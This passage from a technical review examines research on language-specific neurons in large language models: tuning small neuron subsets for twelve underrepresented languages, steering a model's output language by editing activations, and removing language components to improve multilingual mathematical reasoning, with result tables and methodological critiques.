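The debate continues. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still described each neuron as contributing to several features depending on context. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the newer view some support by showing that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the units from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to separate mixed concepts. Critics of Cammarata's essay include Chris Potts of Stanford, who called it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*.

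Replacing neurons' activations with constant values can damage a task even if each neuron has only one job, which would explain the failure that Mondal and colleagues found. Suppose a neuron responds only to "không", the Vietnamese word for "not". This neuron is language-specific, and it matters for XNLI because negation often creates a contradiction. Holding its activation at any constant value, high or low, removes the information about which sentence contains the word.

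Results from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, make this explanation more plausible. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If Llama and Mistral work the same way, all four replacement values, even the 90th percentile that was supposed to represent a strong response, erase the activations that matter most. But Tigges and colleagues also found some truly polysemantic neurons, and their results on weak activations come from one model. Keeping just the strongest 7.8% of activations in that model's selected experts, the blocks of neurons it uses for a given token, raised prediction loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and found that the largest Gemma 3 had to keep 21.5% of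 its neurons on each token, and the smallest 37.9%. Weaker activations may therefore matter more in models like those that Mondal and colleagues used, which have no separate experts.

Editing neurons can work if they are chosen or changed differently. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. They used those neurons' output vectors to steer models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did, though they weren't trying to improve performance in a particular language. The method in *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) blends new values into the existing activations instead of overwriting them, which preserves the differences between tokens. It improved transfer between languages, which suggests that replacing activations with constant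 values was at least part of the problem.

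## Tuning small subnetworks for twelve underrepresented languages

Mondal and colleagues trained language-specific neurons on English examples and saw no improvement. In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Baeumel and colleagues (2025, revised February 2026) trained them on text in the target languages instead, and most scores rose. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B for Afrikaans, Estonian, Georgian, Icelandic, Latvian, Lithuanian, Macedonian, Maltese, Nepali, Slovak, Slovenian and Welsh. Their study provides the best evidence so far on what the choice of neurons contributes because, unlike the earlier training studies by Zhao's and Kim's teams, it compares the chosen neurons with both random neurons and LoRA on the same text.

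### Choosing and training the neurons

The researchers computed LAPE over the twelve languages, using 100 megabytes of web text for each. They kept the neurons that scored in the lowest 5% and were highly active in at least one language. For Maltese in Llama, this gave 3,015 neurons. They trained all the gate, up and down weights of each selected neuron, 12,288 per neuron, so the Maltese set has 37.0 million weights, or 0.46% of the model. The smallest set in Llama was for Georgian, with 1,150 neurons (0.18%), and the largest was for Welsh, with 6,020 (0.92%).

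These sets overlap. The twelve counts for Llama add up to 37,547, but 5% of its neurons is about 22,900, so a selected neuron belongs to at least 1.6 languages on average. Related languages, such as Latvian and Lithuanian, share the most neurons. English was not one of the twelve, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a neuron is inactive in English.

For each language, they trained a separate copy of the model to predict the next word in up to 100 million tokens of web text. Everything outside the selected neurons stayed frozen, including the attention weights. Every 500 steps they measured the model's loss on target-language sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of professionally translated sentences, and they kept the version with the lowest loss. FLORES-200 also supplied one of the translation tests and the text behind the reading and topic tests, so choosing versions this way may have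 slightly inflated every method's scores.

### Results on Llama

The target-language average covers four translation tests (two in each direction between English and the target language), a reading test called Belebele, and SIB-200, which asks for the topic of a sentence. The English average covers six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. These are Llama's averages over the twelve languages:

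| What was trained | Target-language tests | English tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.56 | 63.08 |
| Language-specific neurons | 33.02 | 63.01 |
| Random neurons | 29.89 | 58.82 |
| IA3 | 30.05 | 63.20 |
| LoRA | 28.41 | 56.10 |
| All feed-forward weights | 21.81 | 38.57 |
| All weights | 11.88 | 25.51 |

IA3 freezes the model and scales certain activations, each by its own learned multiplier. Here, those activations are the keys and values in attention and the neurons in the feed-forward part. A multiplier of 0.5, for example, halves a neuron's contribution. IA3 learns only about half a million multipliers, roughly one for every 70 weights in the Maltese set. It can strengthen or weaken existing neurons but can't change what they add to the output, which may be why it did no harm and taught the model little.

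Training the language-specific neurons produced the largest gain, 3.5 points, and left the English average almost unchanged. The average over six tests hides where the gain came from, though:

| Test, Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained | LoRA | Random neurons | Language-specific neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English (BLEU) | 24.2 | 25.3 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Translation from English (BLEU) | 12.5 | 16.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
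| Belebele, reading (%) | 66.5 | 56.6 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| SIB-200, topics (%) | 40.9 | 33.4 | 34.1 | 44.9 |

Training random neurons achieved more than nine-tenths of the translation improvement that came from training neurons selected by language. The two sets differed mainly on reading and topics, where training random neurons lowered both scores by almost seven points. Selecting neurons by language therefore added little to the translation gains, but it prevented those losses.

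Even tuning the selected neurons barely improved reading scores, which rose by an average of 0.3 points. That rise comes entirely from Maltese, which went from 57.7% to 66.4%. The average for the other ten languages in the test fell by half a point.

### Random neurons in the other two models

The abstract states that the method "consistently outperforms" random subsets, among other baselines. That is true of Llama's overall averages, but the per-language results in Gurgurov and colleagues' appendix are closer for the other two models. Here are the averages over the twelve languages:

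| Model | Target-language tests: untrained | Random | Language-specific | English tests: untrained | Random | Language-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6 | 29.9 | 33.0 | 63.1 | 58.8 | 63.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 26.2 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 67.8 | 59.6 | 64.5 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 25.7 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 72.7 |

Tuning random neurons worked better than tuning the selected ones in seven of the twelve languages on Mistral. In Latvian, the random neurons scored 31.2 and the selected ones 27.4. Aya gained about ten points with either set, probably because the twelve languages are not among the 23 it was built for, which left it much room to improve. In all three models, tuning the selected neurons preserved more English ability than tuning random ones, but not all of it. Tuning Mistral's Welsh neurons, for example, lowered its English average from 67.8 to 60.9.

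Selection probably reduces the damage because it leaves out neurons that are active in every language, and changing those neurons affects everything the model does. Depth may also matter. Most of the selected neurons are in the later layers, whereas a random draw matched only in number would be spread over the whole model. Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, trained Gemma 3 4B on text from five language families and then restored the original weights in some of the layers. Restoring the middle layers recovered the most reading comprehension. LAPE might therefore protect reading comprehension simply because it selects few neurons in those layers. Training random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones would test this.

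Other ways of choosing which weights to train also reduce damage. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) scored weights by their importance on 500 samples of mostly English instruction data, rather than looking for weights tied to the target language. They froze the most important half and trained the rest on 200 million tokens of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo. In a 7-billion-parameter model, performance on English tasks fell by an average of 3.4%, compared with 20.3% after full fine-tuning. The model also beat the fully fine-tuned one on all the target-language tests. Freezing randomly chosen weights protected English less well.

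In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) found something similar with attention heads in small models. Tuning heads that had little to do with the task sometimes raised target-language accuracy as much as tuning relevant heads, but tuning the relevant ones most reliably preserved performance in the original language.

Some evidence suggests that selection can help with learning too. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) studied models whose neurons are divided into experts. Fine-tuning the experts that a related language used most gave 78.7% on MultiBLiMP, a grammar test, compared with 73.8% for random experts. The researchers tried five learning rates for every method, so the difference probably isn't due to a rate that happened to suit one method. Gurgurov's team used a single rate for the selected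 neurons, the random neurons and LoRA, and LoRA in particular might have done better with a different one.

### Which languages gained

On Llama, Maltese gained 8.8 points, Estonian 6.7, Nepali 5.8 and Afrikaans 5.0. Most of the others gained two or three points, and Georgian lost 1.1. On Mistral, Maltese gained 17.7 points and Welsh 10.4, but Slovenian lost 2.4 points, Nepali 1.8 and Latvian 0.2.

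Gurgurov and colleagues found that languages with less text on the web tended to gain more, presumably because the models had initially learned less of them. Maltese fits this pattern well, but Estonian doesn't, since it is one of the better-supported languages in the group. Estonian's score on the topic test rose from 40% to 56%, which accounts for nearly two-fifths of its overall gain. For Nepali on Llama, the topic test accounts for more than three-fifths.

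That test is small, with 204 sentences per language, and its scores vary widely. After training on random neurons, Llama scored 54% in Slovenian and 11% in Latvian. Guessing among the seven topics would give about 14%, so in Latvian the model must often have failed to name a valid option. Some differences between languages may therefore reflect whether the model still answers in the expected format rather than how well it knows the language.

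The researchers suggest that the languages that declined had too few trainable neurons. Georgian does have the smallest set in Llama, but Nepali declined in Mistral despite having one of the largest sets there (5,567 neurons), while Macedonian gained 2.7 points with only 2,403. They didn't vary the 5% cutoff, so they didn't test how the number of neurons affects the results.

### Changes in the weights and representations

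Training changed the down weights three to five times as much as the gate and up weights, with the largest changes in the later layers. Gurgurov and colleagues reason that the gate and up weights only need to select features the model already has, while the down weights must combine those features in new ways for the target language.

This would suggest that the down weights matter most, but another of their experiments doesn't bear that out. They trained only some of the weights of the selected neurons in six languages:

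| Weights trained, Llama 3.1 8B | Average over six languages |
|---|---|
| None | 31.92 |
| Down | 34.42 |
| Up | 34.57 |
| Gate and up | 34.63 |
| Up and down | 35.83 |
| Gate, up and down | 36.23 |

Training only the up weights worked about as well as training only the down weights, even though the down weights change much more when the gate, up and down weights are all trained, so the size of a change is evidently a poor guide to its importance. Changing both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output worked better than changing either alone. The gate weights contributed little.

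The researchers also checked whether tuning brings a language's internal vectors closer to those of other languages. They ran translations of the same sentences through the model and computed the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors a and b:

similarity = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The study compared each target language with nine widely spoken ones, including English, Arabic and Chinese. Llama's average similarity across layers and languages was about 85.6% before training. Tuning the selected neurons raised it to 90.5%, compared with 87.7% for random neurons, 87.5% for LoRA and 87.3% for full fine-tuning.

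Gurgurov and colleagues take this as a sign that the languages are better aligned, which might help abilities transfer. But full fine-tuning also raised the similarity while ruining the model's scores, so greater similarity doesn't imply greater ability. The comparison also includes only translations of the same sentence. If training made all the vectors more alike, unrelated sentences would move closer together too, which could make the model worse at telling meanings apart. Comparing translated pairs with unrelated pairs would show whether this happened.

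### A weak full fine-tuning baseline

Full fine-tuning on Maltese or Welsh text reduced Llama's average score by more than half. Part of the drop seems to come from the model failing to answer questions at all. PIQA, one of the English tests, offers two options per question, so a model that had forgotten the facts but still picked an option would score about 50%. After full fine-tuning on Welsh, Llama scored 4%.

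For some languages, training all the feed-forward weights improved translation more than neuron tuning did. In translation from English into Maltese on FLORES-200, Llama scored 9.2 before training, 20.9 after neuron tuning and 24.3 after training all the feed-forward weights. For Welsh, the corresponding scores were 14.8, 25.6 and 29.1. The advantage of neuron tuning was that the model could still do the other tests afterwards.

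Other studies have done much better with full fine-tuning. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, trained all the weights of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Basque text alone. Its average score on Basque exams rose from 42.3% to 54.8%. Its ability to infer a task from a few examples hardly changed (41.3% to 41.2%) when tested with lists of numbers and letters.

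Elhady and colleagues used about 4.7 billion tokens, almost 50 times as many as Gurgurov's team. They also averaged each update over 256 passages, whereas Gurgurov's team used two. Updates based on two web pages are very noisy, which may do particular harm when every weight can change. The tests differ too, because Elhady and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, which remind the model how to answer. It's hard to say which difference matters most, but full fine-tuning clearly doesn't have to damage this model so severely. In the experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues, it reduced performance on English tasks by about a fifth, compared with three-fifths here.

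Adding English text to the training data might also have helped. When Elhady and colleagues trained the older Llama 2 7B on Basque alone, its score for inferring tasks fell from 44.7% to 20.1%. When one-fifth of the text was English, the score was 43.4%, and the Basque exam average rose by 6.7 points rather than 1.5. Gurgurov's team trained their baselines only on the target language. Citing limited computing power, they ran full fine-tuning, LoRA and IA3 only on Llama, so the only comparison for Mistral and Aya is tuning random neurons.

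### Missing tests

None of the tests requires several steps of reasoning. The researchers stopped each answer at the first line break or after 128 tokens, which would cut off most worked solutions in mathematics. Belebele is the closest to a reasoning test in the target languages, and tuning the selected neurons hardly improved Llama's score on it. The larger gains on Mistral and Aya in some languages, such as Mistral's rise from 41% to 72% in Maltese, show that tuning can improve a model's comprehension of a language it handled poorly. That might help it with the wording of a mathematics problem, but nobody has tested these tuned models on one.

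The study also can't show how much of the gap with English the tuning closed. Belebele has the same questions in English, but the results don't include an English score for it. The study's English scores come from other tests, so they aren't comparable with the scores in the target languages.

"General capabilities" in the paper means performance in English. The appendices contain no task results for any non-target language, so they don't show whether a model tuned on Latvian got worse at Lithuanian or French. The similarity measurements do involve other languages, but French vectors can move closer to Latvian ones without the model's French improving. The similarity might even have increased because the French vectors themselves changed. The missing results matter because the neuron sets overlap, so tuning Latvian neurons also retrains many that LAPE assigned to Lithuanian.

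### Why these gains appeared and Mondal's did not

Both teams used LAPE and the same Llama and Mistral models, but nearly everything else differed:

| | Mondal and colleagues | Gurgurov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Use English task training in another language | Learn more of the target language |
| Training text | English examples of the task | Up to 100 million tokens in the target language |
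| Training method | LoRA masked to the neurons, plus attention and the classification head | Neurons' own weights, everything else frozen |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 (XNLI), 0.00005 (XQuAD) | 0.0001 |
| Target languages | Vietnamese, Hindi, Urdu, Chinese | Twelve with less training text |
| Tests | Sentence inference, reading | Translation, reading, topics |

Gurgurov and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the languages and to the use of LoRA instead of direct training. Neither team isolated these factors, but some of the results offer some evidence about them.

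LoRA alone doesn't seem to prevent learning. In Gurgurov's experiments, training LoRA on target-language text raised translation scores but damaged other abilities. Those experiments didn't mask LoRA to particular neurons, so a masked version might still learn less. The much lower learning rate on XNLI could also have limited learning in Mondal's neurons.

The training text is probably more important than the choice of neurons. Tuning random neurons improved translation in Gurgurov's study but improved nothing in Mondal's, so neuron choice can't fully explain why the results differ. Neurons that are nearly inactive on English sentences learn little from them. Zhao's team found that gains from target-language articles stopped growing at about 400 articles, but in Gurgurov's tests with 50 to 200 million tokens, results kept improving with more text for most languages and got steadily worse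 for Lithuanian.

The choice of language probably affects the gains as well, since the least-supported languages tended to gain most. But Zhao's team had reported gains in German and Chinese, so well-supported languages can improve too.

The choice of tests may account for more of the disagreement than either team's explanation suggests. Mondal's team didn't test translation, where Gurgurov's method helped Llama most consistently. On reading, the skill both teams tested, Gurgurov's average for Llama rose by only 0.3 points. Neither team has trained the same neurons with both methods, on both kinds of text, and given every version the same tests, which would be the clearest way to separate the explanations.

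## Changing language neurons while the model runs

Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so one model can favour Korean for one user and run as normal for the next. Researchers have used steering both to make a model write in a chosen language and to make it answer more accurately in that language. Kojima and colleagues had partly achieved the first by fixing neurons at set values, but the replacements that Mondal and colleagues tried had mostly failed to improve accuracy.

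### Four operations

Let a be a neuron's activation on one token, and a′ its activation after the edit. The edit can take four forms:

replace: a′ = v

add: a′ = a + b

multiply: a′ = m × a

zero: a′ = 0

The values v and b usually come from text in the target language. Suppose a neuron's average activation on Thai text is 0.5, and its activations on three tokens of the current text are −0.1, 0.2 and 1.0:

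| Edit | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Replace with 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Add 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply by 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing a neuron's activations with a single value erases the differences between tokens, and here it also weakens the strongest response. Adding the same amount to every activation preserves those differences. Doubling the activations widens the differences but makes negative activations more negative. Setting the activations to zero raises the first token's activation, which was negative.

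### Making a language more probable

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* compared several of these edits on Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs-v3, a family trained mainly for Southeast Asian languages. It tested a small and a larger model from each family, ranging from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers used LAPE to choose neurons across 18 languages, including Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili. They kept Tang and colleagues' cutoffs but used only about 30,000 words of text per language, compared with Tang and colleagues' 100 million tokens.

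To compare the edits, they devised a score called Language Steering Shift (LSS). It uses simple facts with the answer in 15 languages, such as "Dublin is the capital city of Ireland". If the sentence is in English and the edit strengthens Chinese neurons, the model's preference for Chinese is

preference = log P(answer in Chinese) − log P(answer in English)

LSS is the percentage of facts for which the edit increases this preference. For example, if the edit raises the probability of the Chinese answer from 0.001 to 0.002 and lowers that of the English answer from 0.60 to 0.58, the fact counts as a success, although the model would still almost always answer in English. An edit can therefore reach an LSS of 100% without changing the output language.

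Here are the averages for Indonesian sentences steered towards 14 other languages. The paper's averages are slightly lower because they count Indonesian itself as a zero.

| New value of the neurons | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sentence average in target-language text | 95.7 | 96.3 | 99.0 |
| Median sentence average in target-language text | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.5 |
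| Highest activation in the current sentence | 69.7 | 84.9 | 68.9 |
| Current activation plus that highest activation | 67.6 | 83.5 | 65.8 |
| Zero | 43.7 | 45.2 | 43.9 |
| 10th percentile | 19.3 | 14.6 | 10.4 |

Activation values from target-language text worked best, probably because values from the current sentence are too low. Tamil neurons are barely active on Indonesian text, so even their highest activation there is low. Using that activation gave an LSS of 1.1% for Tamil in Qwen, compared with 100% for values from Tamil text. Steering from Indonesian to Malay reached only 47.6% in the same model. The two languages share many neurons, so the edit strengthens both.

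Zeroing the English neurons shifted between 84% and 100% of the Indonesian facts towards English, when it should have shifted them away. If these neurons are usually slightly negative on Indonesian text, setting them to zero would raise their values, as with the first token in the example.

### Commonsense, knowledge and translation

The researchers then applied the first edit in the table to three multiple-choice tests. Include-lite has exam questions, some on regional knowledge. XWinograd asks which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, and XCOPA asks which of two sentences is the likelier cause or effect. "Own" is the average change when, for example, the edit strengthens Thai neurons on Thai questions. "Other" is the change when it strengthens another language's neurons on those questions. All figures are in percentage points:

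| Model | Include-lite, own | Include-lite, other | XWinograd, own | XWinograd, other | XCOPA, own | XCOPA, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.16 | −0.36 | +0.17 | −3.38 | −0.04 | −1.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.26 | −0.17 | −0.03 | −7.19 | −0.22 | −5.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.25 | −1.03 | +0.15 | −3.38 | +0.07 | −1.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.87 | −0.77 | +0.29 | −5.46 | +0.13 | −2.24 |
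| SeaLLMs-v3 1.5B | +1.02 | +0.54 | −0.76 | −6.83 | −0.18 | −3.18 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B | +0.38 | −0.11 | +1.27 | −6.71 | −0.44 | −5.49 |

The paper's reported gains of up to 10% are the best single cases. Averaged over the six models, changing a language's own neurons moved its scores by +0.5 points on Include-lite, +0.2 on XWinograd and −0.1 on XCOPA. Changing another language's neurons moved them by −0.3, −5.5 and −3.3, respectively. The harm on the two commonsense tests, XWinograd and XCOPA, is therefore far clearer than any benefit. Less-supported languages did somewhat better on XCOPA, with own-language gains in Quechua, Estonian, Swahili and Tamil, particularly in the SeaLLMs models.

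A user can switch steering off, so the losses matter mainly when the setting is wrong, for instance if someone changes from Thai to English mid-conversation. None of the three tests requires a worked solution, so the small gains are weak evidence of how steering affects mathematics.

For translation from English, the researchers used one prompt that named the target language and another that said only "the target language". These are BLEU scores for SeaLLMs-v3 7B:

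| Translation into | Named, unsteered | Named, steered | Not named, unsteered | Not named, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 30.5 | 29.1 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| Indonesian | 30.0 | 30.6 | 0.5 | 26.9 |
| Portuguese | 31.0 | 31.2 | 0.6 | 19.1 |
| Russian | 17.0 | 13.4 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Swahili | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Steering raised BLEU sharply when the prompt didn't name the language, because it supplied that missing information, but it did little or made the translation worse when the prompt did name it. Across the paper's 96 combinations of model and language, steering raised BLEU in 80 without the language named and lowered it in 66 with the language named. Some combinations still improved noticeably with the language named, such as Gemma 2 9B in Swahili (from 12.2 to 14.9) and Qwen2.5 7B in Indonesian (from 21.3 to 23.4).

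### Adding instead of replacing

*Language Arithmetics* combines two of the operations. It adds each target-language neuron's average activation on target-language text to its current activation, and it multiplies the neurons of the question's language by zero, or sets them to a small negative value. The test was stricter than LSS because the model had to write an answer. Llama 3.1 8B received six short questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages, and a language identifier checked whether it answered in the language it was being steered towards. With the largest neuron sets, the success rates were:

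| Method | Strengthen target language only | Also silence the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Replace | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| DiffMean | 37.5% | 51.2% |

DiffMean adds the difference between the average activations for the target language and for the other 20. Addition worked best, and silencing the original language helped every method. Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German were among the easiest languages to force. The paper didn't rigorously test the fluency of the forced answers.

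In the amplification study, adding to the neurons' activations worked no better than replacing them. But both edits took their values from the current sentence, so adding a weak value was unlikely to help much.

*Language Arithmetics* also added activations in Llama and Mistral, testing them on XNLI, XQuAD, Belebele and translation. The effects were mostly neutral or modest gains of up to 10–20%. Translation and question answering improved more consistently than inference and reading comprehension. These results are more encouraging than those Mondal and colleagues got by replacing activations in the same two models. However, strengthening the neurons of almost any language improved results in Hindi and Urdu, which is hard to explain as better access to those languages. Adding activation to random neurons would show whether part of the gain comes from disturbing the model, regardless of which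 neurons are changed.

Silencing neurons also showed that the model falls back on some languages before others. When the researchers silenced Llama's English neurons and asked it questions in English, it sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. When they silenced the French neurons too, the answers that switched language were mostly in Russian. Some answers stayed in English, so the selected neurons can't be the only thing keeping the model in English.

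### Making Hindi or Spanish the default

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) wanted Llama 3 8B to start in Hindi or Spanish when the prompt doesn't specify a language. Their method, Neural FOXP2, edits sparse autoencoder features. They call these features language neurons, though they are not neurons in the usual sense.

The method first selects features that are more active on Hindi sentences than on the same sentences in English, and that make Hindi tokens more probable when increased slightly. It then finds the few directions that account for most of the differences between the matched sentences. Finally, in a block of early-to-middle layers, it pushes the selected features along those directions and subtracts part of what they have in common when the model defaults to English.

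Saha and colleagues measure success by the total probability of Hindi tokens minus that of English tokens, over the first three tokens of the answer. The Hindi edit raised this difference from −0.55 to 0.30, and the Spanish edit raised the equivalent figure for Spanish from −0.52 to 0.30. Editing the same number of random features raised the Hindi figure only to −0.49. The Hindi edit made Spanish only slightly more likely (an increase of 0.03), but the paper's main table includes no such check for any other language.

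According to the abstract, the method improves Hindi and Spanish performance in translation, question answering, inference and summarisation, but the results table shows a change of −0.01 in the overall task score. Saha and colleagues warn in their limitations section that starting in a language is different from being proficient in it. Their results support only the claim that the method gets a model to start in the target language.

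### Steering towards and away from English

A model's language can also change without any selection of neurons or features. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, moved the whole vector at one layer along a single direction. He tested seven models of about 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each pair of languages, he collected the vectors of 10,000 to 20,000 parallel sentence pairs, computed their main directions of variation, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. The edit is

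h′ = h + α Δ d

where h is the vector for a token, d is the direction (with length 1), and Δ is the average distance between the two languages along it. A strength α of 1 moves the vector by the typical difference between, say, English and Chinese. The direction itself matters a great deal. In one setting on Qwen 3.5 2B, the edit made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, while a random push of the same size reached 2.7%.

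Srivastav tried many layers and strengths, and counted an output as a success if it was clearly in the target language and not too repetitive. The table gives the share of successes over all the settings tried:

| Model | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 28.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7% | 36.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 11.1% | 46.4% |
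| Qwen 3.5 9B | 6.6% | 82.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.9% | 34.5% |

In every model, steering from Chinese to English succeeded across more settings than steering from English to Chinese. Each of the four larger models in the table still had at least one setting that gave complete control in either direction. In the two models tested with English and Spanish, steering towards English also succeeded across more settings. Neither direction had a consistent advantage between Chinese and Spanish.

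Strong edits broke the output when made in late enough layers, typically from about three-quarters of the way through the model. This happened in all 20 combinations of model and direction that Srivastav tested at every depth. The text became repetitive and usually drew on a narrower range of words. Even when the output stayed fluent, steering could change the meaning. In one of the most successful settings, an automatic judge compared 18 steered answers with the unsteered ones and found that 13 kept the facts and two contradicted them.

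Srivastav also gave Qwen 3.5 2B 200 English science questions from a test called ARC-Easy and steered it into Chinese:

| Condition | Reasoned in Chinese | Gave a valid answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Asked to use Chinese | 70.5% | 99% | 85.5% |
| Steered moderately | 98% | 87% | 80.5% |
| Steered strongly | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Much of the loss under moderate steering came from answers in an invalid format. Of the 174 valid answers, 92.5% were correct, though the questions with invalid answers may have been harder. Qwen could evidently reason in Chinese about these questions, but steering it to do so gave no advantage over its original reasoning in English. The unusable answers under strong steering would still have scored perfectly on a test that measured only output language.

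Prompting can work nearly as well as steering. In another test on the same model, asking for Chinese worked 83% of the time, steering 90%, and the two together 95%. For English, either method alone reached 100%. Saha and colleagues' baseline, an instruction to use Hindi or Spanish, was much less effective, which made their edit look better by comparison.

### Removing language to improve reasoning

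All these edits strengthen a language. In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead removed some of the language information, reasoning that this might help a model reason better if its language and reasoning are separable. This is a different team from the Zhao and colleagues behind PLND.

At each layer, they averaged the vectors for the last token of the questions in each language. They separated what these averages had in common from what varied, and kept a small number of directions that captured the variation. With those directions as the columns of a matrix S, the edit is

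h′ = h − λ S Sᵀ h

Sᵀh measures how far the vector h extends along each language direction, S turns those measurements back into a vector, and λ sets how much of that vector to subtract from h. Suppose h is (3, 4) and the only language direction is (0, 1). The language component is then (0, 4), so λ = 0.5 leaves (3, 2) and λ = 1 leaves (3, 0). The operation is called a projection because, at λ = 1, it keeps only the part of h that lies along directions that don't distinguish languages.

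In the main experiments, they removed this component in the middle layers and put it back in later ones, so that the model could still answer in the right language. All ten models they tested improved on MGSM, by between 0.5 and 3.5 points on average over eleven languages. Four of them, with the other ten languages averaged separately from English:

| Model | English | Ten other languages | Share of the gap closed | Output in the question's language |
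|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.4 → 92.8 | 67.6 → 68.6 | 4% | 79.8% → 84.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 96.4 → 96.0 | 82.9 → 84.4 | 11% | 27.2% → 27.3% |
| QwQ 32B | 95.6 → 97.6 | 82.1 → 83.4 | 9% | 56.4% → 60.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 79.2 → 84.8 | 41.2 → 44.5 | 9% | 84.4% → 84.4% |

These are small gains in reasoning, and they didn't come from answering more often in English. R1-Distill-Llama improved most, and English gained more than the other languages, so the gap between them grew. The paper highlights cases where Swahili accuracy more than doubled or rose by over 10%. In R1-Distill-Llama, Swahili accuracy doubled from 3.2% to 6.4%, which is eight more correct answers out of 250.

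The results are consistent across ten models, so they are unlikely to be pure chance, but individual scores are less dependable. The unmodified Qwen2.5 3B scores 60.8% in Russian in the main results and 71.2% in a later comparison, perhaps because of a misprint or a change of setup. This 10.4-point difference is larger than almost any gain in the paper. The main results also lack a control that removes random directions.

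Removing more of the component raised MGSM accuracy further, but the models increasingly answered in English, and their internal vectors for other languages moved towards those for English. Some of the improvement at those strengths may therefore come from reasoning in English. Removing the component in the upper layers sharply reduced the use of the question's language, so these layers seem to matter most for choosing it. When Zhao, Guo and colleagues strengthened the component instead, mathematical accuracy fell, most steeply in QwQ. On this evidence, strengthening the language signal is a poor way to improve mathematics, even if it keeps the answer in the right language.

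They also compared the projection with training Qwen2.5 3B on 7,500 competition problems, machine-translated into ten languages. The original model averaged 55.8% on MGSM, compared with 59.0% with the projection, 60.3% after reinforcement learning, and 49.1% after supervised fine-tuning. All eleven of the supervised fine-tuning scores are multiples of 10, which is very unlikely with 250 problems per language, so the researchers probably tested that model on far fewer. The comparison with reinforcement learning is more informative. The projection came close on average without any training, but in Bengali it raised the score only from 35.2% to 40.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 53.2%.

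## Training chosen layers or attention heads instead of neurons

The training studies covered so far all began by choosing individual neurons. A neuron may be too small a unit if the model fails at a whole step in a weaker language, such as reading the question or recalling the right fact. In the Korean mathematics experiments, tuning one whole layer worked less well than tuning 100 neurons, but other groups have had good results from training several layers or a few dozen attention heads.

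### Six layers and a set of translations

An older method, QAlign, trains all of a model's weights in two stages. The model first learns to translate mathematics questions into English, then learns from English problems with worked solutions. In *SLAM*, Fan, Mu and colleagues (2025) argue that the translation stage damages the model's reasoning because it changes many weights that have little to do with language. They kept only that stage and trained only a few layers.

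To choose the layers, they ran the same questions through the model in ten languages and recorded R, the share of a layer's feed-forward neurons that were active in each language. A layer's score is the spread of these shares:

MSD = average over languages of (R − mean R)²

If two languages activate 40% and 50% of a layer's neurons, the score is 0.0025. If they activate 44% and 46%, it is 0.0001. Fan and colleagues considered only the layers before the point where other languages' active neurons overlap most with those for English, and kept those with above-average scores. In Llama 2, these were the first six layers. The score depends on how many neurons are active but not on which ones, so two languages that use different halves of a layer would add nothing to it.

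They then trained the feed-forward parts of those six layers, 8% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model, on about 124,000 translations of questions and solutions into English. They started from MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 that had already learned from English mathematics problems. Scores are in percent:

| Model | MGSM, English | MGSM, nine other languages | MSVAMP, all ten languages |
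|---|---|---|---|
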